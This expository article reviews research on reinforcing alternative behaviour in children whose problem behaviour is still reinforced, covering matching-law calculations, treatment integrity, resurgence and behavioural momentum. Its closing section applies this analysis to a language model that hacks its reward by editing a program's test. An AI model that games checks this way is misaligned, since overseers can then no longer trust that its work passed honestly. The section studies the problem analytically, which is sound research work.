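
### Seven children and four experiments

Athens and Vollmer treated the first seven children who came to them with problem behavior that other people were reinforcing. They saw five in a clinic and the other two, George and Clark, in their classrooms. All seven could already make the alternative response but rarely did. The response was a request for attention, a toy or a break for six of the children, and compliance (doing what an adult asks) for Justin.

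Problem behavior and the appropriate alternative stayed on equal VI schedules throughout, with an average wait of 20 seconds. In the comparison phases, each response also earned 30 seconds of the same reinforcer immediately. All seven children began with more problem behavior than appropriate behavior. A child who divided responses about evenly would have collected nearly every reinforcer on both schedules, so the researchers concluded that the children had a bias toward problem behavior.

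The researchers then arranged for the alternative to produce longer, better or more immediate reinforcement than problem behavior did. When the first difference was too small, they tried a larger one.

| Child | Feature | Difference that was too small | Difference that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lana | Duration | | A toy for 30 seconds, against 10 |
| Justin | Duration | A break of 30 seconds, against 10 | 45 seconds, against 5 |
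| Justin | Quality | A break with a preferred toy, against a break with a less preferred one | Three preferred toys, against one less preferred |
| Kenneth | Quality | Praise, against a reprimand | Praise, hugs and tickles, against a reprimand |
| Corey | Delay | A toy at once, against 30 seconds later | At once, against 60 seconds later |
| Henry | Delay | A break at once, against 30 seconds later | At once, against 60 seconds later |
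| George | All three | | 30 seconds of praise and friendly contact at once, against 5 seconds of disapproval after 10 |
| Clark | All three | | 30 seconds with a favorite toy at once, against 5 seconds with a less preferred toy after 10 |

Lana's aggression stopped when a request earned her three times as long with the toy as aggression did. Justin, a seven-year-old with ADHD, improved only slightly with the same threefold difference and needed a ninefold one. In the quality experiment he did better at first, but he stopped playing with the toy and his problem behavior rose again. The researchers didn't have the video games he had asked for, so they gave him three toys instead of one, and he improved again. This second improvement therefore came from more toys as well as better ones.

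Kenneth's results show that a preference test can fail to predict how a child will respond in treatment. Before treatment, he chose toys that led to praise over toys that led to reprimands about 98 percent of the time. Yet when requests brought praise and problem behavior brought reprimands, he kept shifting between the two. The therapists had noticed that he often guided their hands to his stomach to be tickled. Once requests also brought hugs and tickles, his problem behavior fell. It rose when the researchers made the consequences for the two behaviors equal again and fell when they restored the difference.

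Henry's aggression and disruption dropped to zero in both phases with a 60-second delay. Corey's behavior changed more gradually, perhaps because his delays were often shorter than planned. Further problem behavior did not restart the timer, so if he hit again 40 seconds into the wait, the toy arrived only 20 seconds after that hit. He also had strep throat during the last phase, which makes part of his record hard to interpret, but his problem behavior stopped after the illness.

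George's and Clark's behavior changed quickly each time the researchers introduced the combined treatment. Neither had any problem behavior at follow-up, which took place one month later for George and two months later for Clark. Their teachers ran some of the follow-up sessions. Clark had been so aggressive that he was the only pupil in his classroom, but after the study he joined a class with four other pupils.

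George's therapists had to raise an arm to keep his blows from reaching their heads, and this blocking might have acted as extinction or punishment. But they also blocked his blows during the functional analysis, when he still hit often, so the blocking probably doesn't explain his improvement.

### Why several advantages together do more

The matching equation multiplies the advantages together, which may explain why the combined treatment worked best. Suppose a child has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bias of 2 toward problem behavior, as in the earlier worked example, and discounts delay with a k of 0.2. An immediate reinforcer is then worth three times as much as one that comes after 10 seconds. Suppose also that the better reinforcer is worth twice as much as the other. With the durations and delay that George and Clark had, the equation predicts the following.

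| Advantage of the alternative | How many times as much it is worth | Predicted share of problem behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 67% |
| Better quality | 2 | 53% |
| Immediate, against a 10-second delay | 3 | 45% |
| 30 seconds, against 5 | 6 | 32% |
| All three | 36 | 10% |

The real share would probably fall further, because a child who rarely hits also gets fewer of the reinforcers available for hitting. The twofold value for quality is a guess. Klar (who earlier published as Elizabeth Athens) and Vollmer (2013) acknowledge in *A parametric evaluation of the differential reinforcement of alternative behavior procedure* that quality is difficult to quantify.

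Combining features could also help in ways the equation leaves out. A longer reinforcer alone would not help someone like Rufus, who responded to quality and ignored duration and delay, but a combined treatment would also include better quality. A child may also notice a large difference in several features more easily.

Athens and Vollmer did not compare single and combined changes in the same child, so George and Clark might have done just as well with longer reinforcers alone, as Lana did.

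In *Further investigation of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior without extinction*, Briggs, Dozier and colleagues (2019) treated four people whose destructive behavior got them out of demands. Improving the quality of the reinforcer for compliance was enough for two of them, and the other two needed a reinforcer that was both better and larger. When the researchers then reinforced compliance less often, as a family eventually has to, three of the four needed the better and larger reinforcer to keep destructive behavior low. At least one person for whom better quality had been enough therefore now needed a larger reinforcer too.

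### Reducing what problem behavior earns

An adult can also widen the gap by making problem behavior less rewarding. In *Effects of continuous and intermittent reinforcement for problem behavior*, Worsdell, Iwata and colleagues (2000) first reinforced every request and every instance of problem behavior in five people. They then reinforced only every second problem response, then every third, then every fifth, while still reinforcing every request. Four of the five people shifted toward requests.

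For two participants, the researchers eventually reinforced only every twentieth instance of problem behavior, so rarely that the schedule may have amounted to extinction. They also reduced reinforcement in the same order for everyone, so some of the improvement could have come from more practice with the request.

Kelley, Lerman and Van Camp (2002), in *The Effects of Competing Reinforcement Schedules on the Acquisition of Functional Communication*, tried to avoid the first of these problems. They taught requests to three children aged nine and ten while keeping problem behavior on the same reinforcement schedule throughout. They based the schedule on the longest runs of unreinforced problem behavior in the children's everyday lives. About one aggressive act in eight earned the reinforcer for Roger and Gary, and about one disruptive act in six for Jennifer. At first, every request earned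 the reinforcer.

Roger learned to clap his hands to get a dish scrubber he liked, and his aggression fell. Gary never learned to touch a card to get a break, and his aggression stayed high for 24 sessions. Jennifer rarely touched her card without help in 27 sessions. Gary and Jennifer both needed extinction. The therapist also had to block Jennifer from throwing the materials, because throwing them out of reach gave her a short break even if the therapist didn't intend one.

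The matching equation would not have predicted Gary's failure. Requests produced eight times as much reinforcement per response as aggression did. On ratio schedules, even for a child with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bias of 2 toward aggression, the equation predicts that aggression will make up less than 1 percent of responses. But the equation describes choices between responses a person already makes, and Gary had not learned to make the request on his own. All the children in Athens and Vollmer's study could make their requests before treatment, which may be one reason they did better.

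It therefore makes sense to teach the request before expecting it to compete with problem behavior, ideally in a setting where problem behavior has not been reinforced. Mace, McComas and colleagues (2010) give another reason to do this in *Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior Increases Resistance to Extinction*. They found that DRA made problem behavior more persistent during later extinction. Problem behavior persisted less when they had taught the alternative in a separate setting than when they had taught it where problem behavior was being reinforced. A family that hopes to use extinction later could make it harder by starting DRA in the usual place.

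Lowering the quality of the reinforcer for problem behavior has had mixed results. Randall, Walters and colleagues (2024), in *Degrading Reinforcement Quality for Target Behavior During Differential Reinforcement Without Extinction*, tested this with five undergraduates and two buttons, one of which stood in for problem behavior. At first, either button earned 30 seconds with the tablet the student had ranked highest. If the student chose the "problem" button three times in a row, it began to earn a lower-ranked tablet. If the student chose the other button three times in a row, the student then had to complete a math problem, and later two or more, to earn the best tablet.

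Adil and Kat switched from the "problem" button to doing math for the best tablet only when the button earned their lowest-ranked one. The other three showed no clear switching point. Each student took part for only about an hour, and pressing a button lacks the history of reinforcement that hitting has. Even so, the result is consistent with the doubt about Worsdell's study. If an adult makes problem behavior less rewarding without improving the alternative, the reward may have to shrink almost to nothing before the person switches.

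### Offering food instead of a break

Treatment is particularly difficult when children hit to escape work. If working and hitting both earn a break, a child who complies has to finish some work before getting the break that hitting would bring immediately. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding compliance with something other than a break.

In a 1997 study by Cathleen Piazza and others, three people's problem behavior got them both breaks and things such as toys or attention. Giving a break for compliance reduced problem behavior in one person, even though problem behavior still earned a break. When the researchers added a second reinforcer to the break for compliance, that person improved faster and another improved too, but the third needed extinction.

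Slocum and Vollmer (2015), in *A Comparison of Positive and Negative Reinforcement for Compliance*, tested whether food would work as a reward for compliance without a break. Five children aged four to eight received instructions almost continuously, and problem behavior always earned a 30-second break. In some sessions, following an instruction also earned a 30-second break. In others, it earned a small snack, such as a piece of potato chip, and the next instruction came three seconds later.

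| What compliance earned | Average reduction in problem behavior | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Brief praise only, before treatment | | 11% |
| A 30-second break | 48% | 23% |
| A snack | 79% | 55% |

Food reduced problem behavior in all five children, while breaks reduced it only in Nicholas and Stephen. The reduction with food reached 90 percent only for Ali and Braiden. Their functional analyses had shown that problem behavior also got them things they wanted, so a positive reinforcer was not entirely new to them. The sessions lasted five minutes, too short to show whether the children would tire of the snacks. For Ali, however, the researchers gradually cut the food to about one snack for every ten instructions she followed, and her problem behavior stayed low.

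The order of treatments can also matter. Slocum and Vollmer describe a 1999 study by Joseph Lalli and others in which breaks for compliance worked for a boy called Jay only if he had first earned positive reinforcers for complying.

A child in the food sessions could have earned snacks by working and rest by hitting, yet problem behavior was close to zero by the end. Food may have been worth more to the children than rest. Slocum and Vollmer also suggest that the food may have made the work less unpleasant, which left the children with less reason to escape. In a 2010 study by Lomas, Fisher and Kelley, three people's escape behavior fell when they received food and praise regardless of what they did.

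If the second explanation is right, the reinforcer for one response lowered the value of the reinforcer for the other. The matching equation doesn't account for this, because each reinforcer's value in it is independent of the other's. A parent might then do better by making a chore more pleasant than by giving a longer break after it.

### How often it has worked

The table shows how many people in each study had less problem behavior even though it still earned reinforcement. All but the first three studies deliberately gave the alternative an advantage.

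| Study | People who improved without extinction |
|---|---|
| Fisher and others, 1993 | 1 of 3 |
| Hagopian and others, 1998 | 0 of 11 |
| McCord and others, 2001 | 0 of 2 (both needed extinction) |
| Piazza and others, 1997 | 2 of 3 (the third needed extinction) |
| Worsdell and colleagues | 4 of 5 |
| Kelley and colleagues | 1 of 3 (the other two needed extinction) |
| Athens and Vollmer | 7 of 7 |
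| Slocum and Vollmer, with food | 5 of 5 |
| Kunnavatana and colleagues | 3 of 3 |
| Briggs and colleagues | 4 of 4 |
| MacNaul and colleagues | 4 of 4 |

In total, treatment succeeded for 1 of 16 people without an advantage and 30 of 34 with one. The real gap is probably smaller, because the studies defined success differently. Hagopian required a 90 percent reduction, which only two of the five children in the food study reached.

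The later researchers also kept adjusting treatments until they worked. In Athens and Vollmer's six attempts to change a single feature, the first difference was large enough only for Lana. Clinicians can make the same adjustments and should expect to need them.

Publication bias is another concern, as it was with the studies of effort, because a researcher with two disappointing cases may never write them up. It helps that the Athens and Slocum studies took the first eligible children who came along, so the researchers could not have chosen the most promising ones. Kelley's paper also shows that failures are sometimes published, but we still don't know how many were not.

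Reviews that cover only published work can't solve this problem. Hannah MacNaul and Leslie Neely reviewed DRA without extinction for autistic people in 2018, and Randall and colleagues cite their review as an example of work on combining amount and quality. Morlino describes a 2020 review by Trump and colleagues, which found the approach effective, though results varied from person to person.

### Are equal payoffs ever enough?

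Equal reinforcement for problem behavior and an alternative usually failed to displace the problem behavior. All seven children in Athens and Vollmer's study favored problem behavior under this arrangement, and breaks for compliance failed for three of the five children in Slocum and Vollmer's. Equal reinforcement also failed for all three of Kunnavatana and colleagues' participants.

But Nicholas, Stephen and one of Piazza's participants improved when compliance and problem behavior both earned a break. Roger kept clapping after the researchers reduced reinforcement to one clap in eight, the same rate as for aggression. Justin's breaks twice became equal again after a period of 45 seconds against 5. His problem behavior returned the first time but stayed low the second time.

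Roger's and Justin's results suggest that a preference can sometimes persist after the temporary advantage that produced it ends. Roger's result fits the matching law, which allows any division of responses when ratio schedules are equal.

Relying on this would be risky. The other six children in Athens and Vollmer's study returned toward problem behavior when the payoffs became equal. Justin started both of his experiments with more problem behavior than compliance, so any preference he acquired in one probably did not last until the other. An adult who wants to remove the alternative's advantage should do it gradually and watch what happens.

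### What to change first, and when to stop

Once a child can make the request easily, quality is probably the best feature to improve first. It was enough for two of Briggs and colleagues' four participants, and it outweighed amount and immediacy for most people in the button tests. In *Varying reinforcer dimensions during differential reinforcement without extinction*, a 2023 laboratory study by Iannaccone and colleagues, college students pressed buttons, and the reward for the "problem" button stayed the same while the reward for the other button improved. According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes research for clinicians, better quality reduced "problem" responses the most and caused no temporary burst of them. As with Randall's students, the results may not carry over to hitting.

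Improving the quality of a reinforcer also doesn't require an adult to wait while a child is in danger. If better quality isn't enough, the adult can make the reinforcer last longer. Athens and Vollmer suggest that a child who injures himself for attention could get brief attention after self-injury and a much longer spell of conversation, laughter and hugs after a request.

Delaying the reinforcer for problem behavior is harder to recommend. Corey and Henry needed a one-minute delay, which is a long time to leave a child who is hitting. George and Clark's delay was only 10 seconds, but their treatment also changed the duration and quality of reinforcement.

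No single size of advantage has worked for everyone. Lana needed no more than a threefold difference in duration, while Justin needed a ninefold difference. A clinician who can't spend weeks testing could reasonably start near George and Clark's values, with 30 seconds of something the child loves against five seconds of something ordinary, and leave out the delay if it would be dangerous.

Adults eventually have to reinforce the alternative less often, and problem behavior may then return. If it still produces its reinforcer, it is likely to persist. In *Concurrent Schedules of Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior*, Fleck, Bourret and Jehle compared reinforcing one alternative with reinforcing several at once. Reinforcing several made problem behavior less likely to return, or prevented its return, when the researchers disrupted the treatment. A child who can ask for a break,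 ask for help or point to an easier worksheet may therefore be better protected than a child who has only one communication card.

None of these studies tested a rule for when to give up on treatment without extinction. Kelley and colleagues added extinction after 24 ten-minute sessions (four hours) for Gary and 27 (four and a half hours) for Jennifer, and they acknowledge that more time might have helped. Behavior often changes slowly when both responses are reinforced, so a few bad sessions are weak evidence that the treatment has failed.

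How the child uses the request is more informative. A child who asks often but still hits may need a larger advantage for asking over hitting. A child who never asks, like Gary, never earns the reinforcer, so a better one can't help him, and an easier request or more teaching would make more sense. If that fails too, the clinician could try giving favorite foods regardless of what the child does, or extinction if someone can carry it out safely.

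Safety takes priority over the treatment plan at every point. Athens and Vollmer told both boys' teachers to step in immediately if aggression was aimed at another child or likely to cause serious harm, even though stepping in could reinforce the aggression.

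## What happens when the alternative's advantage slips

Parents and teachers who take over a treatment can weaken it in two ways. An omission error is a failure to reinforce the alternative, as when Leo's teacher is helping another pupil and misses his card. A commission error is reinforcing problem behavior by mistake, as when a substitute who doesn't know the plan ends the lesson because Leo bit her. Commission errors are much like planned treatment without extinction, except that nobody has made sure the request still brings more reinforcement than the problem behavior.

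### Which error does more harm

In *Effects of Treatment Integrity Failures During Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior*, St Peter Pipkin, Vollmer and Sloman (2010) compared the two errors, beginning with college students who earned points by clicking circles on a screen. At first, only clicks on the circle that stood for problem behavior earned points, while in the full treatment only clicks on the other circle did. The researchers then used omission errors, commission errors or both to lower treatment integrity, the percentage of occasions on which the plan is followed correctly, to 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent.

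Omission errors alone did not undo the treatment at any level. Even when only about one alternative click in five earned a point, clicks on the "problem" circle earned nothing. With commission errors, alone or combined with omission errors, the treatment stopped working once integrity fell below 60 percent. The researchers then replicated the effects of combined errors with two people with disabilities who had problem behavior at school.

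In *Effects of Blended Integrity Failures on Reinforcement-Based Interventions*, Jones (2021) uses relative reinforcement to explain the failures. The table shows a test of this explanation using the matching equation for ratio schedules, assuming a sensitivity of 0.8 and no bias. In each pair of percentages, the first is the chance that an alternative click earns a point, and the second is the chance that a "problem" click does.

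| Integrity | Chances with both errors | Predicted "problem" share | Chances with commission errors only | Predicted "problem" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% and 20% | Under 1% | 100% and 20% | Under 1% |
| 60% | 60% and 40% | 16% | 100% and 40% | 2% |
| 40% | 40% and 60% | 84% | 100% and 60% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% and 80% | Over 99% | 100% and 80% | 29% |

The explanation fits combined errors well, because the advantage shifts to the "problem" circle between 60 and 40 percent, where the treatment failed. It fits commission errors alone less well, because the treatment still failed below 60 percent even though the alternative always had the better chance of earning a point.

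A leftover preference for the "problem" circle could explain this. With a bias of only 1.5 toward it, its predicted share at 40 percent integrity rises from 11 percent to about half. Effort may also have contributed, since clicking the closer circle saves time when both usually produce reinforcement. Either way, the treatment can still fail when a teacher honors every request but gives in to hitting often enough.

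Researchers have commonly treated 80 percent integrity as adequate. Jones tested that level in four students, with both omission and commission errors. DRA worked consistently when the alternative was on a ratio schedule, but not when it was on a fixed-interval schedule, which reinforces the first response after a set time. This complicates Myerson and Hale's advice to put the alternative on an interval schedule. During the interval, requests produce no reinforcement, but one in five problem responses still does. A teacher who wants to answer requests only at intervals therefore has less room for commission errors.

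### Why earlier treatment still mattered

Clinical research had usually tested DRA under ideal conditions, always reinforcing the alternative and never problem behavior. In *Evaluating Treatment Challenges with Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior*, Vollmer, Roane and colleagues (1999) started with full treatment and then varied how consistently they reinforced each response. Participants shifted toward problem behavior when the schedules favored it, but they kept a preference for appropriate behavior that the current reinforcement schedules alone did not predict.

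One likely reason is that a child who has almost stopped hitting rarely finds out that hitting works again. If he hits once a day and adults give in to one hit in five, hitting will work only once every five days on average. A child who has never had full treatment may hit 50 times a day, and at the same rate adults would give in ten times a day. Practice could also matter, since full treatment makes the request familiar and lets the child see it work many times.

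St Peter Pipkin and colleagues likewise found that the order of conditions affected their results, both in the laboratory and at school. An error rate that is harmful before a period of good treatment can therefore be harmless after one. This protection isn't universal, since one participant in a 2014 study by Leon and others complied little at 50 percent integrity whatever had come before. Starting with full treatment doesn't make errors safe, but it is still sensible because it gives the adults some time to correct them.

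### When requests stop working

Problem behavior that is no longer reinforced can still return when the alternative is reinforced less, which behavior analysts call resurgence. In a 2009 study, Volkert and others taught children with developmental disabilities to make requests and withheld reinforcement for problem behavior. When they stopped reinforcing requests too, problem behavior returned in two of three children. In a second experiment, they moved abruptly from reinforcing every request to every twelfth, and problem behavior returned in all three.

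These results seem to conflict with the circle-clicking experiment, where omission errors were harmless. Marsteller and St. Peter (2012), in *Resurgence During Treatment Challenges*, suggest that the size of the change may be one reason, because a drop to one in five is smaller than a drop to one in twelve. They compared a mild reduction with complete failure in three adults who clicked circles for points. When about 70 percent of alternative clicks earned points, each adult made a few clicks on the old circle and then stopped for at least the last five minutes of the phase. When no clicks earned points, the old response came back more strongly. The results were similar with Nathan, a seven-year-old autistic boy whose problem behavior got him out of social interaction.

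The researchers counted resurgence if the old response occurred more often in any single minute than in any of the last three minutes of treatment, so a click or two was enough. A parent who misses three requests in ten will probably see an occasional hit, which doesn't by itself mean the treatment has failed.

Resurgence is common even when clinicians reduce reinforcement deliberately. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* examined 25 cases in which clinicians did this after functional communication training. Destructive behavior returned at least once in 19 of the cases. It returned in 47 of the 111 individual reductions, and in half of the reductions for children who were trying to escape something.

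Extinction reduces problem behavior without necessarily making its resurgence smaller. Brown, Greer and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Resurgence following differential reinforcement of alternative behavior implemented with and without extinction*, first with people who had destructive behavior and then with rats. In one treatment, both responses earned reinforcers. In the other, only the alternative did, and the researchers gave extra reinforcers regardless of behavior to keep the overall rate of reinforcement equal. Problem behavior was lower, as a proportion of its original rate, during and after the treatment with extinction. But when reinforcement for the alternative worsened, resurgence was similar after both treatments. A child whose hitting still earns reinforcers during treatment will therefore be hitting more when requests begin to fail, and will probably hit more afterward as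 well.

### How far relative reinforcement explains the return

Herrnstein's equation can't explain resurgence if it includes only current reinforcement. When hitting produces no reinforcers and one request in twelve still does, all of the reinforcers come from requests, so the equation predicts no hitting. When neither response produces reinforcers, the equation makes no prediction, because each response's share of reinforcement is zero divided by zero.

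Researchers have corrected the account by including past reinforcement. In a theory called Resurgence as Choice, each response has a value based on the reinforcement it has produced over time, with recent experience counting more. Suppose that after months of treatment, hitting has a remaining value of 2 and asking has a value of 38. Hitting should then make up 5 percent of the two responses. If asking stops working and its value falls to 8, hitting's share should rise to 20 percent, even though hitting has produced no new reinforcement.

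This version keeps the main idea of the matching law, that a response can increase because its competitor has become worse. It also fits the preference Vollmer and colleagues found in 1999, since a long run of successful requests would keep the value of requesting high for a while. But it needs extra assumptions about how quickly old reinforcement loses its influence, and no one can infer those from a child's current reinforcement alone.

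Learning that requests sometimes fail may also help. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, report that earlier experiments reduced resurgence by alternating between sessions in which the alternative response worked and sessions in which it didn't. They tested in rats whether shorter periods without reinforcement would have the same effect. A family could try something similar by having short, clearly marked times when the tablet is unavailable, before the battery runs out unexpectedly.

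### Behavioral momentum

Behavioral momentum theory explains the return differently. It compares behavior to a moving object, with response rate as its velocity and resistance to change as its mass. Reinforcing a response raises its rate, but all the reinforcers a person gets in a setting make what they have learned to do there more persistent. That would explain Mace and colleagues' finding about where to teach a request, because the breaks Leo earns with his card in his classroom would also make his biting there more persistent.

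*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives a version of the theory's equation for practitioners, which is equivalent to:

log(Bt/B0) = −t(c + dr + pRa)/√(r + Ra)

B0 is the original rate of problem behavior, and Bt is its rate after time t in extinction. Problem behavior used to earn reinforcement at rate r, and the alternative earns it at rate Ra. The terms in the first parentheses weaken problem behavior. They represent the broken link between the behavior and its reinforcer (c), the change caused by the missing reinforcers (d), and the disruption from reinforcing something else (p). The square root represents persistence.

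When requests stop working, Ra disappears from the first parentheses because alternative reinforcers are no longer disrupting problem behavior. It stays under the square root because the reinforcers already delivered have made problem behavior more persistent. The table uses illustrative values of r = 60 per hour, c = 1, d = 0.001, and p = 0.05, with t counted in sessions.

| Problem behavior as a share of its original rate | Requests earned 120 an hour | Requests earned 30 an hour |
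|---|---|---|
| After five sessions of treatment | 0.2% | 4% |
| One session later, after requests stop working | 34% | 21% |

The richer treatment works better while it lasts and leads to more relapse when it ends. Nevin, Mace and colleagues (2016) tested this trade-off with pigeons and children in *Effects of Signaled and Unsignaled Alternative Reinforcement on Persistence and Relapse*. Seven pigeons pecked one key for food and then a second key, which delivered food four times as often under one set of colored lights as under another. When the first key had originally delivered food often, six of the seven had more resurgence after the richer treatment, as the theory predicts. Only two did when the first key had originally delivered food less often, and resurgence was greater overall in that condition, which is the opposite of the prediction.

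The children were four autistic boys with severe problem behavior. Therapists in different colored T-shirts reinforced requests at two rates, usually about once every 30 seconds and once every two minutes. Problem behavior fell at both rates, and then the therapists stopped reinforcing requests. The figures below are the average rate of problem behavior in the next five sessions, as a percentage of its rate before treatment.

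| Boy | After frequent reinforcement | After infrequent reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Jose | 155% | 66% |
| Norman | 324% | 100% |
| Jeremy, second test | 33% | 7% |
| Jeremy, third test | 20% | 39% |

Jeremy hardly responded in his first test, after a change of medication had subdued him, and the fourth boy showed no measurable resurgence. The striking results for Jose and Norman don't establish that momentum was the cause. An account based on choice could predict the same difference, because a boy whose requests had worked every 30 seconds also lost more when they stopped working.

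### A separate signal

Reinforcing requests less often would normally mean ignoring many of them, which is unkind and may teach the child to stop asking. Nevin and colleagues avoided this by signaling when a request would be reinforced. A therapist set a countdown timer, and when it sounded, the boy asked for the iPad or food and got it. The boys soon made nearly all their requests after the signal. Jose, for example, made 1.77 requests a minute when the timer allowed two. When requests were later no longer reinforced, all four boys generally kept asking longer where reinforcement had been infrequent.

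Nevin and colleagues conclude that infrequent reinforcement with a signal may be the best arrangement, but their last experiment supports only part of this. For four new pigeons, the alternative key lit up only when food was available. All four had more resurgence after the richer schedule, though for one the difference was tiny. But the signal also made the treatment less effective than it had been for the earlier pigeons, perhaps because the birds had no reason to peck the alternative key between signals and so had more time to peck the first key. No child in the study received the same treatment without a signal.

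Newer clinical evidence is less favorable to infrequent reinforcement. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 24 children and excluded three who had little or no resurgence. For three of the remaining children, the only change was that requests were reinforced less often, and this reduced resurgence in just one of them. In the other two, resurgence was about 97 and 155 percent higher than after frequent reinforcement. Longer treatment reduced resurgence in four of six children.

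When the researchers measured resurgence against each child's earlier rate, reinforcing problem behavior less often before treatment seemed to help all six children who received that change. Measured in acts per minute, it helped only three. One boy, Owen, averaged 11 acts a minute in the condition meant to protect him and 9.8 in the other. Mitteer and colleagues call momentum theory an imperfect framework and see no sign that starting with frequent reinforcement makes later resurgence worse. A clinician therefore has little reason to withhold reinforcement from a child who is just learning to ask. The timer is more useful later, when adults can no longer honor every request.

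### Telling an effort problem from a delivery problem

When problem behavior returns, the request that replaced it may have become too much work, or the adults may have stopped reinforcing it properly. Suppose Maya has learned to tap her father's arm for attention and has almost stopped hitting him. A month later she is hitting ten times an hour. Her family may have begun to insist on a full spoken sentence, which takes more effort than a tap. Another possibility is that she can still tap, but her father is often on the phone and doesn't respond.

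| In one hour | End of treatment | Full sentence required | Father often on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed requests | 20 | 4 | 22 |
| Requests begun and abandoned | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Requests answered | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Average wait for an answer | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Hits | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Hits that brought attention | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The full sentence works quickly and every time, while fewer than a third of hits work. Maya still rarely completes the sentence, which suggests that the effort is the problem. An observer who counted only completed requests would miss the seven she started but gave up on. When her father is on the phone, she asks as much as ever but gets an answer only 41 percent of the time, so the problem there is inconsistent reinforcement.

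Hits suggest omission errors if they follow unanswered taps, and effort if they follow half-finished sentences. If Maya's father still answered every tap at once, but hits were rising along with the share of hits that brought attention, commission errors would be the more likely cause. If Maya taps her mother as often as before but has stopped tapping her father, the tap itself probably hasn't become too hard.

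These signs are clearest early on. After weeks of unanswered taps, Maya may stop tapping, and her record will then look much like an effort problem. The observer should go back to the first bad sessions and check whether the answers or the requests declined first. If the record doesn't show which, her father can answer every request immediately for several sessions without changing what he asks of her. If that doesn't reduce the hitting, he can keep answering as quickly and accept an easier request.

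## Applying the comparison to a model trained on reward

Clinicians have to estimate from observation how strongly a child's behavior follows reinforcement. But developers choose a language model's learning rule, so they can calculate how a difference in reward should change how often the model hacks the reward instead of completing the task honestly.

The model from the earlier example can either repair a program or edit its test. On each attempt, it hacks by editing the test with probability p and otherwise tries the repair. H is the average proxy reward for a hack, and C is the average proxy reward for an honest attempt. If passing the test earns 1 and failing earns 0, H and C are the two pass rates.

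Policy gradient methods make a sampled output more likely when it scores above a baseline and less likely when it scores below. The effect is easiest to follow in the log-odds of hacking, z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the model hacks half the time and rises as hacking becomes more likely. After an attempt with reward r, a basic policy gradient method changes z as follows, where b is the baseline and η sets the size of the step:

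- After a hack, z changes by η(r − b)(1 − p).
- After an honest attempt, z changes by −η(r − b)p.

Hacks make up a share p of attempts and honest attempts make up 1 − p. Weighting each change by its share gives:

average change in z = ηp(1 − p)(H − b) − η(1 − p)p(C − b) = ηp(1 − p)(H − C)

The baseline cancels out, so the average push toward hacking depends on the difference in expected reward between hacks and honest attempts, and on p(1 − p), which is largest when the model hacks half the time. If hacks pass 95 percent of the time and honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time, the push is 0.0875η when p is 0.5 but only about 0.0035η when p is 0.01.

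In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived an equation of the same form for GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem. They tested its main prediction by training a small model on Python problems and adding random errors to the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when correct programs were more likely than incorrect ones to earn the reward, and fell when they were less likely.

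### Equal rewards, unequal rewards and untried hacks

When H and C are equal, the average push is zero, so rewarding honest work as much as hacking doesn't remove a hacking habit. A model that hacks on one attempt in ten will, on average, keep doing so, even if its honest attempts always pass.

A single training run can still drift because it samples a limited number of attempts. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes GRPO as drifting among equally rewarded solutions until one or a few dominate. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a small simulation in which three correct answers started equally likely, but one came to dominate.

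Adding a less rewarding response changes the result too. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts are hacks, 50 percent are honest repairs that pass and 40 percent are failures, and that training can adjust all three separately. Hacks and successful repairs both earn 1 and failures earn 0, so the average reward is 0.6. The push on each response is η times its frequency times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.20η for successful repairs and 0.04η for hacks. Successful repair grows relative to hacking because it started out more common. If the model had started out hacking more often than it succeeded honestly, hacking would have grown relative to successful repair.

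A lasting advantage for hacking drives the model toward hacking on every attempt, but a rare hack spreads slowly at first. If the advantage stays constant, a hack that starts at 1 percent of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts at 10 percent, and a hack that starts at 0.1 percent takes about 76 times as long as the one that starts at 10 percent. During that time the model may get better at honest repairs, which raises C and could remove the advantage. But once hacking is common, the model makes few honest attempts and has little chance to get better at them.

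Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the training score as the model moves away from its original probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that scores best under such a penalty. For two responses, its result becomes:

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p0/(1 − p0)) + (H − C)/β

Here p0 is the original probability of hacking and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the model originally hacks 1 percent of the time and hacking has an advantage of 0.35, it ends up hacking 25 percent of the time when β is 0.1 and 92 percent when β is 0.05. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. A typical KL penalty would therefore do little to prevent hacking when the advantage is this large.

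If p is zero, the push is zero, however large the reward for the hack. Language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, but training samples a limited number of attempts. A hack with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would appear in only about a tenth of training runs of 100,000 attempts each. This may partly explain a result in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where only two of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to hack. A model that never solves a problem honestly can't earn a reward for doing so either, just as Gary couldn't earn a break with a card he never touched.

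### Learning rules that produce matching

A model that always hacks looks very different from Herrnstein's pigeons, which divided their pecks. Much of the difference comes from the schedule. A test that passes 95 percent of hacks, no matter how many the model has already tried, works like a variable-ratio schedule, on which the matching law also predicts exclusive choice.

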